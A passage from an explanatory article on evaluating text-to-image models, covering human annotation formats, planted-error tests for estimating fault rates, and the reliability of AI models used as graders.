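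Some prompts were hard to judge in any format. An annotator may not know what a bottle of Irn-Bru (a Scottish soft drink) looks like, or what makes a sculpture "futuristic". When the researchers kept only prompts with reasonably consistent answers, all four formats ranked the models the same way on the skill prompts. But this filtering favours simple requests. Among the existing prompts, those with the highest agreement averaged 54 characters and those with high disagreement averaged 173. Long prompts contain more details for a model to leave out, so a test restricted to clear cases may miss many omissions.

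In all four formats, annotators judged how well the picture matched the prompt. Even in the side-by-side format, which looks like a vote on Arena, they chose the image that was more consistent with the prompt. They didn't report how satisfied they were, so the data can't show how many people would be satisfied with a picture they had just marked as faulty. A study of satisfaction has to include a separate question about it, and participants should answer that question before checking the picture against the prompt, because checking may change their answer.

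### Matching the format to the fault

In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) suggest using different annotation formats for different faults. Six annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning judged images that three models generated from 30 prompts for each type of fault.

| What annotators judged | Format | Agreement |
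|---|---|---|
| Visual flaws | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.39 |
| Visual flaws | Painting over the faulty areas | 0.82 |
| Text in the image | One yes/no answer | 0.63 |
| Text in the image | Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.81 |
| Text in the image | Marking each word | 0.89 |
| Landmarks, art styles and named things | Yes/no answers | 0.47 |
| Landmarks, art styles and named things | Yes/no answers, with reference pictures | 0.57 |
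| Landmarks, art styles and named things | Similarity rating, with reference pictures | 0.64 |

The reference pictures made the most practical difference. Annotators answered "unsure" 63% of the time without them and 2.5% of the time when they saw three pictures of the real landmark or style beside the generated image. Like the community-informed rubrics for sarees and drums, the references let people check something they didn't already know.

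Higher agreement doesn't prove that the annotators were right, since six people can all overlook the same extra finger. The improvement from painting also comes partly from how the researchers scored it. They reported that extreme disagreement fell from 62% of images to none. But with painting, two annotators counted as disagreeing that strongly only if the areas they marked differed by at least 40% of the whole picture, and small faults can rarely produce a difference that large.

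Annotators also can't mark a missing raven by painting, because there is nothing to paint over. Eldesokey and colleagues acknowledge that missing objects need a different method, and a yes/no question is the obvious one. To keep appearance from influencing the answer, annotators can judge faithfulness and appearance separately. For *DynT2I-Eval* (2026), annotators compared how well images matched the text using a checklist and were told to ignore style. They judged aesthetic quality in a separate task.

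### Planting known errors

Even careful inspectors can miss faults. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting faults themselves. They take a faithful picture, make a copy with one change, such as the raven removed, and show each participant only one of the two. The share of people who approve the faulty copies is the false approval rate, a1, and the share who approve the originals is a0. Unlike the images in the raven survey, the two pictures differ only in the planted error.

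In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) used this method to build more than 4,000 faulty outputs for testing AI graders. The same procedure would work for human users. An image model drew a picture from a prompt, a second model wrote an instruction for spoiling it, and the image model carried out the edit. People then compared the edited picture with the original and discarded errors that were too obvious or nonsensical. They also set aside edits that didn't contradict the prompt, such as a change to the colour of the woman's shoes when the prompt doesn't mention them. Comparing the two pictures is important because an AI edit can alter more than intended, as the Westbrook police discovered when they added a badge.

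Planted errors also help with ordinary outputs that nobody has inspected. If f is the share of faulty outputs, overall approval A equals f·a1 + (1 − f)·a0. Rearranging this gives

f = (a0 − A) / (a0 − a1)

Suppose a company knows only the 84% approval from the invented example of 1,000 images, and a test with planted errors gives a0 = 0.90 and a1 = 0.70. Then

f = (0.90 − 0.84) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.30

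so about 30% of the ordinary images are faulty.

The estimate becomes unstable when users approve faulty pictures almost as often as faithful ones. Any error in A is divided by the gap between a0 and a1, so the smaller the gap, the more the error grows.

| Approval of faithful (a0) | Approval of faulty (a1) | Change in f if A is off by one point |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 1.4 points |
| 90% | 70% | 5 points |
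| 90% | 88% | 50 points |

If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate at all.

Even with a 20-point gap, the estimate needs a lot of data, because a0 and a1 are estimates too. With 1,000 ratings of ordinary images and 400 ratings each of the faithful and faulty pictures, the 95% confidence interval around the 30% estimate would be about 13% to 47%, if all the ratings were independent.

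The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as easy to notice, and matter as much to users, as the model's own. If the planted errors are too obvious, and users approve only 50% of the faulty pictures instead of 70%, the estimate drops to 15%, half the true figure. The people, the question and the setting also have to be the same in both parts, because participants who suspect a test will probably look harder than they do at home.

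### Approval rates that don't carry over

A dataset of images judged by both an AI model and people shows how badly the inverse calculation can go wrong. In *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and five people each judged whether images from ten image models met 1,200 individual requirements, 120 per model. By majority vote, the people judged that the images met 992 requirements and failed 208. Gemini passed 897 of the 992 and 73 of the 208, which gives a0 = 90% and a1 = 35%.

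These rates are for all ten image models together. If they also held for each model separately, one could calculate a model's fault rate from them and the share of its images that Gemini approves.

| Image model | Gemini's approval | Estimated fault rate | Fault rate according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 90.8% | −1% | 7.5% |
| FLUX.2-dev | 82.5% | 14% | 12.5% |
| DALL-E 3 | 70.8% | 35% | 27.5% |
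| SDXL | 60.0% | 55% | 39.2% |

The estimate is close for FLUX.2-dev, much too high for SDXL, and below zero for Nano Banana Pro, which is impossible. With only 120 requirements per model, chance explains some of this. But weaker models probably make more obvious mistakes, so Gemini would have missed fewer of SDXL's faults than the average suggests. A company should therefore measure its users' false approval rate again for each new image model before applying the formula.

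### Helping users inspect an output

Some users could judge faithfulness better if they had more descriptions to compare. Blind people already run the same photograph through several apps and look for contradictions. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a tool that automates this comparison. The tool gets three descriptions of a photograph from each of three AI models and combines all nine into one text that includes the disagreements, such as a tabletop that is "marble or glass or wood", and a summary of where the models agree and differ.

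Fifteen blind and low-vision people used the tool on some photographs. For other photographs, they heard either a single description or a plain list of all nine descriptions. They had up to four minutes per photograph to point out anything unreliable.

| | One description | List of nine | Combined text and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable claims reported per photograph | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
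| Correct reports of false or speculative claims | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (1–7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants made five times as many correct reports with the combined text as with a single description. False alarms also increased, but their share of the reports fell from about one in five to about one in eight.

Part of the improvement is to be expected, because nine descriptions contain more mistakes to find than one. The researchers also chose difficult photographs, so the ratings of perceived reliability don't show how much people should trust descriptions in general. Participants relied on contradictions for 94% of their reports with the combined text, and they would have no contradiction to notice if all three models misread a dose as 100 mg.

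Fourteen of the 15 participants preferred the variations to a single description, although the variations made them trust the descriptions less. Surveys could therefore have shown higher satisfaction with the tool but lower confidence in its descriptions.

### Finding out what the user wants

Checking a picture against the prompt can't reveal what the user wanted but didn't type. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) tried to record more of what the user wants before generating the final picture. In one of their examples, a user types "an app icon for hiking". The system shows pictures of mountains, backpacks, boots and trails, and the user clicks on the best main element. The system adds the choice to a visible list of requirements, asks more questions, and then turns the list into a detailed prompt.

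The system chooses each question by estimating how much the answer would help:

value of a question = importance of the feature × uncertainty about the answer

The system measures uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when all the answers are equally likely. With four equally likely answers, the entropy is 2 bits. If one answer has a 97% chance and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. If two features are equally important, the system would therefore ask about the one whose answer is more uncertain.

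In an experiment, 128 people each had up to 15 minutes to create a picture of their own design, such as a logo or a dream bedroom. Half used the system and half wrote and revised their own prompts. People who used the system rated it 21.84 out of 28 on average for helping them get what they wanted, 19.8% higher than the 18.23 the other group gave ordinary prompting. The two groups didn't differ detectably in perceived workload.

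This finding rests on the users' own ratings, and nobody else inspected the pictures. Answering a series of questions may make people feel more involved in the result, and may also give them the impression that the system understands them. In separate tests, Wen and colleagues used simulated users with a fixed target image. On professional design tasks, one measure of similarity to the target was 30% higher than with the original short prompt, and another was 12% higher. An automatic score for how well the image matched the target's description barely changed, from 0.675 to 0.678.

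The user's wishes may also develop as they work. One participant began with a 21-word description of a bedroom and ended with a 160-word prompt that included pop art and lighting under the furniture. The participant may have had some of these details in mind from the start and discovered others by looking at the options. No one else can tell which, so the user has to judge whether a picture matches the intention, and a satisfaction rating is a reasonable way to record that judgement. But other people can use the written list of requirements to check the picture for missing items.

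### AI graders

Having people inspect every image is slow and expensive, so many developers use AI models instead, but these models can overrate inaccurate images. In *Assessment of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models in Creating Medical Illustrations*, the study of corneal transplant pictures, GPT-4o scored the pictures from both AI systems at 66.6%, while human reviewers scored them at only 29.2% and 37.5%. Every picture had extra irises, or even whole eyes, inside the eye.

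GPT-4o gave the human-made illustrations 100%, about the same as the reviewers did. It evidently distinguished the correct illustrations from the AI-generated ones, but it heavily underestimated how bad the faults were. It also gave the AI-generated pictures of all four operations the same score, 10 out of 15, so its scores didn't separate bad pictures from worse ones. The study covered only a few pictures, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

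Newer graders do better on everyday prompts. On the 1,200 requirements in UniGenBench++, Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human majority 86% of the time and GPT-5.6 87%. A single human annotator agreed with the majority of the others about 95% of the time. These rates are high partly because most requirements were met. GPT-5.6 wrongly approved 68 of the 208 unmet requirements (33%).

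The same graders were much better at ranking image models. Both graders' rankings correlated at 0.96 with the human ranking, because mistakes on individual images largely cancel out in an average. Such a grader is therefore more reliable for a developer comparing two image models than for a user checking whether one picture is right.

Khan and colleagues tested how well GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 grade outputs with planted errors. In some settings, the graders failed to penalise more than half of the faulty outputs. They did worse on generated images than on written answers about images, and had particular trouble with fine details, spatial relations and physical plausibility. They were most reliable when given the faulty output alongside the correct one, which is rarely possible with a new image. Sometimes a grader mentioned the error in its explanation but didn't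 lower the score.

Graders can also be too strict. *KnowVis* (2026) describes one that treated decorative, unreadable writing on a sailor's chart as a serious fault. Older automatic tests have become less accurate as image models have improved. For *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had marked as wrong and judged 190 of them (84%) to be correct. GenEval is the test that showed a loss of faithfulness after training on preference scores, so some of that apparent loss could be GenEval's error. However, GPT-5.5 may have been too lenient, and it examined only rejected images, so the audit doesn't show how many faulty images GenEval passed.

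Using several AI graders is less of a safeguard than it seems, because they can share a standard that people don't. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) had three graders compare 60 pairs of images for how strongly each image expressed a cultural value. The graders agreed with each other on 74% of judgements. People considered half of the pairs about equal, but a majority of the graders did so for only five. Judging cultural values is, however, more subjective than looking for a raven.

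An AI grader can also make the same errors as a similar model that selected the images. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, had an AI model pick the best of 16 images from an ordinary generator and compared it with a single image from a version trained by reinforcement learning (RL). People judged the selected images correct 5.5 percentage points less often than the RL images. A grader based on object detection found a gap almost twice as large. A grader similar to the selecting model found no gap, because it accepted more of that model's mistakes. Bhatnagar recommends checking selected images by hand, and a product that generates several pictures but shows users only the one an AI model likes best would need the same precaution.

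### A study that measures both

A study can combine these methods by recording people's satisfaction, having them inspect the pictures, and then recording their satisfaction again. The following plan uses 400 participants and 60 prompts.

1. **Prepare the pictures.** For each prompt, the researchers make a faithful picture and a copy with one planted error. Half of the errors are subtle and half are obvious. Two reviewers compare every pair to make sure that nothing else has changed.
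2. **Record satisfaction.** Each participant sees ten of the prompts, five with the faithful picture and five with the faulty one, and rates each picture from 1 to 7. A rating of 5 or more counts as approval. The pictures have blind labels, and the instructions don't mention errors.
3. **Inspect.** Only after all ten ratings do participants begin to check. If they inspected each picture straight after rating it, they would start looking for faults by the second one. Half of the participants answer yes/no questions derived from the prompt, with balanced wording and reference pictures where necessary. The other half spend the same time describing the colours in the picture.
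4. **Record satisfaction again.** Participants answer the original question without seeing their earlier rating. They then say whether they would use the picture and, if they reported a fault, whether they had noticed it the first time.

The group that describes colours is needed because people may change a rating just from looking twice. A list of questions about a picture can also lower its rating by suggesting that something is wrong with it, which is a demand characteristic. The faithful pictures help to measure this effect, because their ratings should hardly fall without it.

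Each participant also writes down what a picture must contain, then makes one from their own prompt. They rate it in the same way, while two other people check it against the prompt. If those two find that the picture matches the prompt but the participant is dissatisfied, the prompt probably left out part of what the participant wanted, or the participant dislikes the picture for other reasons.

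For the planted errors, the combinations would mean different things:

| First rating | Inspection | Second rating | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Finds the error | Low | The user missed the error at first and cares about it |
| High | Finds the error | High | The user doesn't mind the error, or is being courteous |
| High | Misses the error | High | The user can't recognise the error, even when asked |
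| Low | Finds the error | Low | The user may have noticed from the start, or dislikes the picture for another reason |
| Low | Misses the error | Low | The user dislikes something else |

When a person's dislike has two possible explanations, their answers alone can't show which is right, but comparing groups helps. If people who saw the faithful version also gave it low first ratings, the planted error wasn't the main reason for the dislike.

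Suppose that approval of the faulty pictures falls from 70% to 30% after people inspect them, and approval of the faithful ones falls from 90% to 85%. Among people who only described the colours, approval of the faulty pictures falls from 70% to 66%, so inspection would account for about 36 points of the 40-point drop. If 30% of a model's ordinary images were faulty and users inspected all of them this way, overall approval would fall from 84% to about 69%, and the faulty share of approved images would fall from 25% to 13%. The gap in approval between faithful and faulty pictures would grow from 20 points to 55, so a one-point error in overall approval would change the estimated fault rate by less than two points instead of five.

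Approval of the faulty pictures might also stay at 70% after inspection. If 90% of participants had found the errors, most of them probably knew about the faults and didn't mind. If only 15% had found them, the study would need better references for users, or inspectors who know the subject.
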